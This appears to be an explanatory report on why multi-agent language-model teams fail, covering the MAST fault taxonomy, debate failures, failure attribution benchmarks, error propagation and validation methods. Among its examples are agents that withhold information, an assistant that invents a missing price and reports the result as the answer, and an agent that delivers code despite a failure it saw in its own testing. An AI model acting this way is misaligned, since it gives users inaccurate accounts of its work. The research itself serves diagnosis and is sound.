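A task fails when the final result of a run does not satisfy the user's request. A faulty step is one wrong message or action within a run. Either can occur without the other. For example, the solar-power reviewer in Microsoft's sample never checks claims, yet many of the paragraphs it approves could still be accurate.

### Failed tasks and faulty steps

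If the research agent in the night-bus team mistook the two-year cost for an annual one, the writing agent could check the accounts, notice the mistake and halve the figure, and the report would be correct despite the faulty step. If the operator had printed the wrong total in its accounts, the report would be wrong even if every agent copied and checked the figure faithfully.

Faulty steps are common in successful runs. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which agents can revise their answers after reading one another's. They had a model look for errors in 500 debates that ended with the right answer, without telling it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

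Some apparent failures come from the grading. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one code library to compare them under the same conditions. One of these methods, AgentVerse, scored 79.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems when a language model graded its answers, but 25.6% when a set of text-matching rules did. The model-based graders agreed with human judgments more than 98% of the time, while the best set of rules agreed only 65% of the time, so most of the answers that only the rules marked wrong were probably correct but in an unexpected format.

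### Reliability

A reliable system succeeds over many runs, so one good result is weak evidence of reliability. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that ten runs all succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

An average score can hide how much a team's results vary between attempts. Suppose teams A and B both solve eight out of ten tasks on average. Team A solves the same eight every time, while team B has an 80% chance of solving each task. If both teams attempt all ten tasks five times, team B will solve only about three of them all five times (0.8⁵ is about 0.33), compared with team A's eight. A user can learn which two tasks not to give team A, but team B could fail on any of the ten.

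Cemri and colleagues ran an AG2 team with GPT-4 six times on 200 school mathematics problems and reported an average accuracy of 84.75%, plus or minus 1.94 points. Accuracy was therefore fairly stable across runs, but the average doesn't show whether the team failed on the same problems each time.

### How the MAST study identified faults

Several later studies build on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), Cemri and colleagues' catalogue of faults. To build it, six experts read 150 traces from five systems: HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts began without a list of faults, described what went wrong, and compared their descriptions across traces until further reading produced no new kinds of fault.

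Three experts then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they labelled the same five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the end, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two annotators agree than they would by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

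A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most faults are absent from most traces. If two annotators each marked a fault in a random 10% of traces, they would agree on 82% of traces, mostly ones that neither had marked.

The experts had written and revised the definitions together, so a kappa of 0.88 may overstate how consistently newcomers would apply them. Human agreement was 0.79 on traces from two systems that were not used to develop the taxonomy.

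Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model label them, using the definitions and some labelled examples. It agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. From these two figures, the agreement expected by chance is about 74%. The model found 77% of the faults the experts had marked, and 83% of the faults it reported matched theirs. Without the examples, kappa was only 0.58.

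The full dataset contains 1,642 labelled traces from seven frameworks: the original five, Magentic-One and OpenManus, an open-source system for general tasks.

### The fourteen failure modes

MAST groups 14 kinds of fault into three categories. System design faults stem from how the developer set up the task, roles and workflow. Misalignment between agents covers breakdowns in communication and coordination. Verification faults include poor checking and ending a run too early.

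| Category | Failure mode | Share of labelled faults |
|---|---|---|
| System design (about 44%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Departing from the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (about 32%) | Acting against stated reasoning | 13.2% |
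| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (about 24%) | Incorrect checking | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete checking | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

In one case of disobeyed requirements, the researchers asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle that did not use a fixed list of words. ChatDev still wrote a program with a fixed list.

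The night-bus team could show several other common faults. The research agent might open the same accounts five times and reach the message limit before the writing agent starts. It might write that it needs to find out which period the figure covers, then act against that reasoning by sending the figure on without checking. If the council's request did not specify whether "cost" meant before or after fares, an agent might pick one meaning without asking. Once the report was finished, the writing and reviewing agents might keep exchanging thanks because neither recognized that the work was over.

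The software library that accompanies MAST includes a short example of a missing check. One agent asks for the sum of 1 and 1, another answers 3, and the first thanks it and declares the task complete.

Faults can also occur together. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which agents were building a file-transfer tool. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files, but the tester wrote tests for a function that squares numbers. The next review accepted those tests as correct, which they may well have been, although they did not check what the reviewer had asked about.

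### What the percentages mean

The 14 percentages are shares of all labelled faults, not of runs, since they add up to 100 even though one run can contain several faults. Repetition makes up 15.7% of the labels, but the annotator found it in 96 of 100 ChatDev runs with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder.

The shares also depend on which traces the researchers collected. AG2 produced 597 of them, and HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus produced 30 each. Another 200 came from ChatDev and MetaGPT running on CodeLlama-7b, a small 2023 model, and contained 1,381 labelled faults, or almost seven per run. The newest model Cemri and colleagues used to run the teams was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

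The systems worked on different benchmarks, so differences between them may reflect the tasks. HyperAgent repaired software, Magentic-One answered questions that required web browsing, and AG2 solved mathematics problems. Even within AG2, system design faults rose from 0.53 per run on school mathematics to 1.19 on olympiad problems.

The labels are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a newer model than o1, to label 851 of the traces. Compared with the original annotations, its labels had a macro-F1 score of 0.372. This score runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed and wrongly reported faults, and gives each of the 14 modes equal weight, so rare modes can pull it down sharply. A disagreement also does not show which model was wrong. Still, the published shares could change considerably with a different annotator.

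Liu and colleagues also found that a team's topology was strongly associated with the kinds of fault it had. Teams that passed work down a line had more withheld or ignored messages than expected, and teams with a central agent had more verification faults. However, each framework in these 851 traces had only one topology, so other differences between the frameworks could explain the association.

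Verification faults are a poor guide to whether a task failed. Cemri and colleagues found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones, and in about 17% and 28% of MetaGPT's. Other faults, such as withholding information, appeared almost exclusively in failed runs, so the researchers concluded that these were more likely to make a task fail. But the percentages fit a sample of only 30 runs per framework, in which information withholding would have occurred just once for each, too rarely to show that it is especially likely to cause failure.

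### How often tasks fail

Cemri and colleagues reported that 41% to 86.7% of tasks failed, depending on the system. These rates come from older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and cannot be used to rank the systems because the benchmarks differed.

In more recent debates run by Pitre and colleagues, on medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, 3,543 of 7,300 runs (about 49%) ended with a wrong answer. The agents used open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, so the figure does not cover teams built on the strongest models of late 2026. A different mix of questions would also have changed it.

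A failure rate also combines very different problems. Huang and colleagues examined AgentVerse, which begins by asking a model to recruit a set number of agents and list them in a required format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a relatively small model, format errors left the team without a final answer and accounted for about 22% of failures on graduate-level science questions, 53% on a broad knowledge test and 57% on competition mathematics.

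OWL, a multi-agent system, failed on 66% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, when it ran with GPT-4.1. Errors in using tools accounted for 45.0% of those failures, and wrong final answers for 36.7%. A reviewer that only reads final answers could not have prevented the tool errors, though a program could have detected many format errors without judging the content.

### Communication failures in debates

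Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. A model summarized each trace and proposed labels, which the researchers grouped into six broad categories. To test the taxonomy, they had people who had not yet seen it describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates. The taxonomy's detailed labels covered 93.4% of the errors these people identified.

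The researchers then compared failed debates with successful ones. Unlike MAST's shares, these percentages refer to runs:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a group decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the agents recover from their mistakes. That is plausible but partly true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct it.

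Two more specific labels are more informative. The agents kept a mistaken interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. They agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Even with these labels, an annotator may find it easier to call an agreement premature when the answer is wrong.

In the first round, when agents answered separately, most errors were in their own reasoning or their reading of the question. Errors in reaching a decision became more common in the second round, after the agents had seen one another's answers.

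### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

To repair a team of agents, a developer needs to find where a run went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Agent accuracy measures how often a method identifies the responsible agent, and step accuracy measures how often it identifies the exact step. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may have taken many steps.

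*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. This misreading was the decisive error, and the later agents only repeated it, so it ended up in the final answer.

Other cases are less clear. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that had to find the missing character in a short computer program. One agent retrieved incomplete definitions of the programming language, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and a third agent made up a solution from them. The paper's method identified the invented solution as the decisive error because correcting it would have helped most, but a developer might reasonably prefer to fix the incomplete retrieval.

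Under the usual definition, the research agent is at fault in the night-bus run because its misreading came first. The reviewing agent could also have saved the report by opening the accounts, but its failure to do so came later. Choosing the earliest error therefore tends to put the blame on the agent that introduced a mistake rather than the validator that missed it.

Much of the research uses Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive error. The 126 short runs average about nine steps, and the 58 long ones about 52. Wang and colleagues' method, using GPT-5 and given the correct answer to each task, found the exact step in 47.6% of the short runs and 24.1% of the long ones. Guo and colleagues did not supply the answers, and their method found the step in 54.0% and 31.0% of runs and the right agent in 66.7% and 58.6%. By comparison, *Structural Baselines Matter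 for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that always blaming the first step would be right in 15.9% of the short runs.

Guo and colleagues' method first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the step used them faithfully, and finally judges the whole run. Checking how agents used information improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points over tracing the messages alone. This is a modest gain, equal to two more correct answers on the 58 long runs.

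The same method reached 80.9% on one set of runs from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 deliberately created failures. Its developers replayed the beginning of a successful run, then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the error made the run fail. This establishes the cause more firmly than human judgment does, but injected errors may also be easier to recognize.

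In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined runs in which one agent played a text game and errors had been injected. The injection process left no recorded reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no such training, scored between 56% and 59% on the original runs. Adding reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 by at most nine points, so they had not relied much on the missing reasoning.

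On another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared injected errors with ones that agents had made on their own. A simple program that looked only at the words in each step found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A high score on injected errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose the failures a developer will encounter. At the accuracy reported for natural failures, these methods can help a developer decide where to start reading a trace, but their output alone doesn't justify changing an agent.

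Models do better on the simpler question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. For software engineering tasks, *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.833 for GPT-5.2 Codex when it could run code and tests, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models too often blamed a defective task when the agent had failed.

### Whether better models will be enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove all the faults in MAST. They compare teams of agents to human organizations, which can fail even when their members are capable. As evidence, they note that changing the workflow or prompts while keeping the same model raised success by up to 15.6 points.

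Their data include even clearer evidence that design matters. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the annotator found agents failing to recognize when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. However, 47 of the MetaGPT runs stopped too early, compared with 1 of the ChatDev runs.

But holding the model fixed cannot show what a better model would do, and the same data suggest that it would help a great deal. Across those two frameworks, 200 runs with Qwen2.5-Coder had 506 labelled faults, just over a third as many as the 200 with CodeLlama-7b. Huang and colleagues likewise found that AgentVerse performed much worse with the two smallest Qwen models they tested, which often missed the required format, than with the larger ones. Faults of this kind may largely disappear as models improve.

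Other failures may persist. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, the choice of model had no statistically detectable effect on premature agreement, mistaken interpretations or ignored corrections. They compared open-weight models, so the result doesn't establish whether the same is true of the strongest models. *Who&When Pro* describes failures as becoming subtler as agents become more capable, which would make them harder to find even if they became rarer. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could run the same frameworks on the same tasks with current models and have people label the traces.

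In Pitre and colleagues' comparisons, better access to evidence improved results the most. Letting agents retrieve text cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce the failure rate, and giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect.

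## Error propagation: when a team does worse than one agent

When an agent works from another agent's output, it can carry over any mistake in that output. Long runs can therefore be fragile even when each step is fairly reliable.

### A chain of ten steps

Suppose a team completes a task in ten steps, and the result is right only if every step is right. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

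0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About four runs in ten therefore contain at least one mistake. With twenty steps, the chance of a faultless run falls to 36%.

Now suppose a validator checks every step and catches and repairs 80% of the errors. An error then remains in only 1% of steps (20% of 5%), and the chance of a faultless run rises to

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

This assumes that the validator never damages a correct step. If it also spoiled 1% of the correct steps, the chance would be about 82%.

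Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, so that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In practice, mistakes often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. If every step is always right on half the tasks and right 90% of the time on the other half, the average is still 95%, but about 67% of ten-step runs have no mistakes, compared with about 60% if the steps were independent.

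A check can also fail when errors cluster. Suppose the night-bus report contains ten figures, and the validator can redo the sums but cannot open the operator's accounts. It might repair 80% of the errors in a typical report. But if the research agent has misread the period that the accounts cover, all ten figures are wrong and the validator repairs none of them. A second validator without access to the accounts would miss them too.

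The model also counts every run with a mistake as a failure, but real teams sometimes recover from mistakes. Pitre and colleagues found errors in most of the debates that ended with the right answer. The calculation shows how length and checking affect reliability, but it cannot predict a particular team's success rate.

A single agent that takes the same ten steps has the same 60% chance of a faultless run, but a team must also hand work from one agent to another. If each of the nine handovers preserves the necessary information 99% of the time, the team's chance falls to about 55%. A team may make up for this loss if its agents work in parallel or correct one another, so only experiments can show whether it does better than one agent.

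### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent and four kinds of team. In the independent team, three agents work on the task without exchanging messages, and the program concatenates their answers. In the centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and reviews their results before combining them. In the decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds without an orchestrator. The hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

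The revised version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of an architecture, a model and one of six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

All configurations had the same tools and task prompts. Kim and colleagues also matched them for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per task, so that a team could not win just by doing more work. The match may be incomplete. The single agent and the centralized team solved almost the same share of tasks overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. By that count, the centralized team must have used about three times as many tokens.

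The results varied greatly between benchmarks. The table gives the single agent's success rate on the four original benchmarks and the relative change for three of the teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
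| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% |

The success rate on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The hybrid team gained 73.2% there and lost 39.0% on PlanCraft.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. In a financial analysis, one agent can study revenue while another studies costs and a third compares competitors. In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an item from the materials it holds, and each action changes what is available for the next. Several agents can't usefully work on such a plan at the same time, and they use part of a fixed budget on messages to one another.

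On the two benchmarks added in the revision, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), the effect of using a team depended heavily on the model. On SWE-bench, working in a centralized team instead of alone raised the share of tasks solved by GPT-5-nano, a small model, from 5% to 35%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%. Each figure comes from only 20 tasks, so the true rates could be about 20 points higher or lower.

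### The 45% threshold

From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. On the two added benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted the outcome for 94% of combinations of model and benchmark.

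The rule has exceptions in both directions. On WorkBench, the single agent succeeded on 62.9% of tasks and the decentralized team still did slightly better. On BrowseComp-Plus, the single agent was well below the threshold, yet the centralized team gained almost nothing.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The threshold depends on a term in the model that measures whether the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's success rate. After adjusting for correlation between results from the same benchmark, that term is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the conclusion the study's most robust finding because a different term, the single agent's success rate itself, remained significant after the same adjustment (p = 0.004). That result mainly shows that teams do better on tasks where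 a single agent also does well.

The results of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus suggest that teams can still help as models improve. Gemini 3 Pro solved 36% of the tasks alone and 50% in its best team, while GPT-5.2 improved only from 45% to 48%. Both results fit the threshold, but they also show that two models with the same score on a general index of capability can gain very different amounts from a team.

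### Two measures of error amplification

In the study's best-known result, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralized team. These figures don't measure how often the teams fail, though they are easy to misread that way.

Kim and colleagues use two measures. Task-level amplification compares final results:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

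The ratio of the team's failure rate to the single agent's is above 1 when the team fails more often. On financial analysis, the centralized team failed on 36.9% of tasks and the single agent on 65.1%. The ratio is 0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57, so the team had 43% fewer failures. On PlanCraft, the independent team failed on 83.0% of tasks and the single agent on 43.2%. The ratio is 0.830 / 0.432 = 1.92, so the team had almost twice as many failures.

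Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3 overall. Their reported average success rates for each architecture give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the centralized team.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure trace-level amplification, which is based on the record of the run rather than its result. It estimates how far errors spread through the agents' messages and reasoning, with the single agent set to 1. Kim and colleagues obtained it from what they call "execution-trace token analysis". Their section on error dynamics describes labelling each token in the agents' reasoning as unique to one agent, shared by several or contradictory. They give confidence intervals for the two factors (14.3 to 20.1 and 3.8 to 5.0), but no formula for deriving the factors from the labels. A reader therefore can't recalculate the 17.2 or determine exactly which quantity is 17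 times as large.

The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The claim that "independent agents make 17 times more errors" is therefore wrong if it refers to failed tasks. The confusion may have begun with the paper, because its first version defined error amplification as the ratio of failure rates and still reported 17.2. The revised version separated error amplification from the ratio of failure rates.

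The statement is also wrong for factual errors, which Kim and colleagues counted separately. Independent agents made 4.6% more of these errors than a single agent.

### Whether the orchestrator contains errors

Kim and colleagues attribute the lower amplification in centralized teams to validation. The orchestrator reviews the agents' work before combining it, whereas independent agents' mistakes go straight into the result. Consistent with this explanation, teams whose agents communicated made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent. Failures to use information established earlier in the run were also much rarer in centralized teams (8.3%) than among independent agents (24.1%).

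However, the two architectures differ in more than validation. Because the independent architecture only concatenates answers, it cannot divide the task, share information or choose between conflicting answers. The orchestrator does all of this as well as reviewing. A more direct test would keep the orchestrator and remove only its review.

Some of the study's results suggest that validation does not explain most of the centralized team's advantage. In financial analysis, independent agents improved on the single agent by 57% without any review, so much of the centralized team's 80.8% gain probably came from something else. The decentralized team, which had no orchestrator, solved slightly more tasks overall than the centralized team (47.7% against 46.3%), although its agents could challenge one another's claims during the debate.

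Kim and colleagues also built centralized teams from a strong and a weak model. In all three model families, the team did better with the weak model as orchestrator and the strong one doing the work. With Claude models, for example, the success rate was 42% in this arrangement and 37% with the roles reversed. This suggests that the orchestrator's review is not the main safeguard, because if it were, the strong model should be most useful as the orchestrator. But the gaps are small enough to be chance, since they come from about 100 tasks.

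The study's regression predicts success rates from features of the task, model and team. It can't separate the effect of error amplification from that of other differences between the architectures, such as the number of messages, because it uses only one amplification value for each of the five architectures. Trace-level amplification did not have a significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. The regression explains about 37% of the variation in results that it had not been fitted to.

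Kim and colleagues report that the regression correctly predicts the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. However, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each of the three newer models.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that, on these benchmarks, teams that exchanged information and reconciled their answers usually did better than teams that concatenated their answers. It is unknown how much of that benefit came from validation.

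### Equal budgets for reasoning

Kim and colleagues' tasks involved tools and changing environments. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied the simpler case of questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the architect of a building in a certain city was born. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers.

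They also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do at least as well. Let C be everything in the single agent's context, M the messages that a team derives from C, and Y the correct answer. An agent that has C could always write the same messages M and then answer from them exactly as the team does. The best possible answer based on C therefore can't be wrong more often than the best possible answer based on M alone. In the notation of information theory,

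I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. In the night-bus team, the accounts are part of C and the research notes are M. Once the research agent has left out the words "two years", no amount of reasoning about the notes alone can recover them.

The argument has two limits. It compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but a real model may overlook a detail in a long context that would be obvious in a short message. It also holds only if the messages contain nothing from outside C. If an agent on the team searches a database that the single agent can't open, the team has more information and the inequality no longer applies.

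Tran and Kiela tested four models on two question sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. The sequential team splits a question into steps and passes messages from one step to the next. In the team with parallel roles, two agents solve the question, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls. The ensemble chooses among several independent answers. The table's percentages are averages over all models and questions.

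| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, three of these teams did better than the single agent, but the models could hardly reason. At 1,000 tokens the single agent had a clear lead. At 10,000 it was still ahead of the sequential team, but its lead over the others had shrunk to less than a point. There were also exceptions to these averages. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate solved 47.0% of the MuSiQue questions, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary single agent.

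The experiment capped each system's reasoning but did not require it to use the full allowance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000, the single agent produced only about half as much visible reasoning as the sequential team. Any resulting bias would favor the team, which makes the single agent's results more impressive.

Tran and Kiela also examined the questions on which the two systems differed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 cases.

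The sequential team did better than the single agent when the researchers badly corrupted the context. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but behind when they replaced 70%. Masking 70% of the tokens had a similar effect, but the single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. Working in explicit steps may therefore help a model separate useful from misleading material, but only when the context is badly corrupted.

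These results do not cover agents with tools, so they don't contradict the large gains in financial analysis. But they show that a team's apparent advantage can come from a larger budget. It can also come from differences in information. Ao and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on multi-agent planning, prove that when two systems differ in both architecture and access to information, comparing their results can't show which caused the difference.

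### False confidence in market forecasts

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, designed an experiment to meet that objection. They gave five kinds of team the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same tools, and varied only how the agents worked together. The teams estimated the probability of 100 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The events were all decided after the model's training data ended, and the agents could see market prices but could not search the web.

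The researchers scored each forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average across forecasts is the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Team | Brier score | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: research, then analysis, then forecast | 0.153 | $0.36 |
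| Three independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Repeated revision until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |
| Market price alone | 0.152 | |

The three independent forecasters did about as well as the team with an orchestrator and cost a third as much. They had no validation, but the program averaged their answers, which can cancel out errors in different directions. This is another reason not to treat concatenation as typical of independent agents.

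None of the differences between teams was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also had no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether any team did better than one agent. No team beat the market price that the agents could look up.

Individual forecasts show more clearly how a team can go wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov looked at the three events on which the teams disagreed most, two of which involve agents that influenced one another. In one, the market put the probability of a certain movement in the oil price at about 59%. The three independent forecasters averaged 58% and the pipeline answered 85%, but the debating agents settled on 12% and the agents that had to agree settled on 15%. The price did move that way. In the other, four teams gave an actress an 83% to 87% chance of an award nomination, close to the market price. The agents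 that had to agree started from different estimates and converged on 35%, but she was nominated.

In the third case, false confidence passed down a chain. The question was whether the Buffalo Bills would win an American football game by more than 7.5 points. The market price was about 50%, and four of the teams answered 50% because they had no useful information. The pipeline answered 25%. Its first two stages had found no real evidence either, but they still produced an analysis, which the last stage turned into a firm forecast. The Bills won by more than 7.5 points, so the pipeline's squared error was 0.56, compared with 0.25 for the other four teams.

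The reasoning behind the 25% estimate was faulty because the final agent treated the existence of an analysis as evidence, even though the analysis was empty. One outcome can't prove that the estimate itself was bad. The pipeline still had the best average score of the five teams. On most events, its first stage apparently produced something useful, and the pipeline passed this on to the later stages just as it had passed on the empty analysis.

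## Validation: what is checked and against what evidence

Validation before delivery means checking a particular piece of generated content before the user receives it. The criterion is the requirement the content must meet, and the evidence is whatever the validator can examine to judge whether the content meets it. The verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive.

The same sentence can pass one check and fail another. "The night bus costs €420,000 a year" is grammatical and matches the research agent's notes, but it contradicts the operator's accounts. If the program records only "validated", nobody can later tell which of these checks it ran.

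### Verification, evaluation and monitoring

Software engineers traditionally distinguish verification, which is checking whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether it meets the user's need. A report that stays under a 200-word limit meets that part of its specification even if it is useless to the councillors who requested it. A validator of generated content may do either kind of check, depending on the criterion.

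Papers about agents often use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, observe that "verification" can refer to self-criticism, confidence estimates, the ranking of several answers or formal proof. Rossiello and Subramanian (2026), in *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics*, describe a "Verification Agent" that produces a "ValidationReport".

A validator judges one new piece of content, often without an answer to compare it with, whereas benchmark evaluation measures a system on a fixed set of tasks, usually with known answers. A team of agents that answers 95% of benchmark questions correctly may still get a new question wrong, such as one about a night bus, and its score can't be used to detect that error. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for business tasks such as processing invoices. Because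 a new invoice may have no reference answer, the system checks the agent's decision against a written book of business rules.

Monitoring takes place after release. In a 2026 report, NIST, the US standards agency, identifies six common categories of monitoring, one of which covers whether a system still works as intended. Monitoring might reveal that councils often complain about wrong costs, but only after they have received the reports.

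### Format and schema rules

The simplest checks use only the content itself. A program can confirm that a report has a title and fewer than 200 words, or that its data match a schema (a description of the required fields and their types). Content that passes these checks has the right form but may still be false.

Afoud and Wu call deterministic checks "gates". They wrote seven for answers to multi-step questions, including tests for empty answers, tool errors and answers of the wrong type. All seven passed an answer that was only an unfilled placeholder. A model acting as a judge caught the error, and the researchers then added a gate for it with three lines of code. A gate always gives the same result for the same answer, but it misses any error that its rule does not describe.

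An answer can also be wrong even when each of its parts passes validation. One question in their study concerned a navigator who had explored the coast of the continent where a certain man was born. The agent correctly found that the man was born in Mexico, but then chose the wrong navigator, which led it to Captain Cook. Each intermediate answer passed because it had the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. A check that compared the steps could have caught the mistake, because the third step required a region and received a person.

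### Execution and tests

Running a program and comparing its output with the expected result provides evidence that is hard to get by reading the code. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) had a model independently write ten programs from the same rules for granting or refusing access. All ten passed a set of chosen cases and 1,000 random requests. Di Santi presents this as a pass under those rules and tests, not as proof of correctness. If the rules had left out an important case, all ten programs could have passed and still been unfit for use.

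Running code establishes much less when there is no expected result to compare the output with. Cemri and colleagues include a trace in which AG2 had to calculate what a shopper spent on an aquarium, rocks, coral, food and 20 fish. The problem did not give the price of the fish. The assistant's program entered it as $20, ran without an error and printed 43, which the assistant reported as the answer. The run confirmed that the program added correctly, but it did not confirm the price the assistant had invented.

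Even a real test suite can miss inputs that matter. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a program for a standard calculation on matrices (grids of numbers). The task stated an equation that every answer had to satisfy. The benchmark's two correctness tests used the same one matrix of each size, and its speed test generated 100 more of each size but discarded the answers. The program received full marks. The paper's validator tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which rounding made the answer violate the equation.

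That input mixed numbers around 10²³ with numbers below 1, so many users would never encounter the fault. But the task allowed such inputs, and the agent that wrote the program delivered it even though it had seen a similar failure in its own testing.

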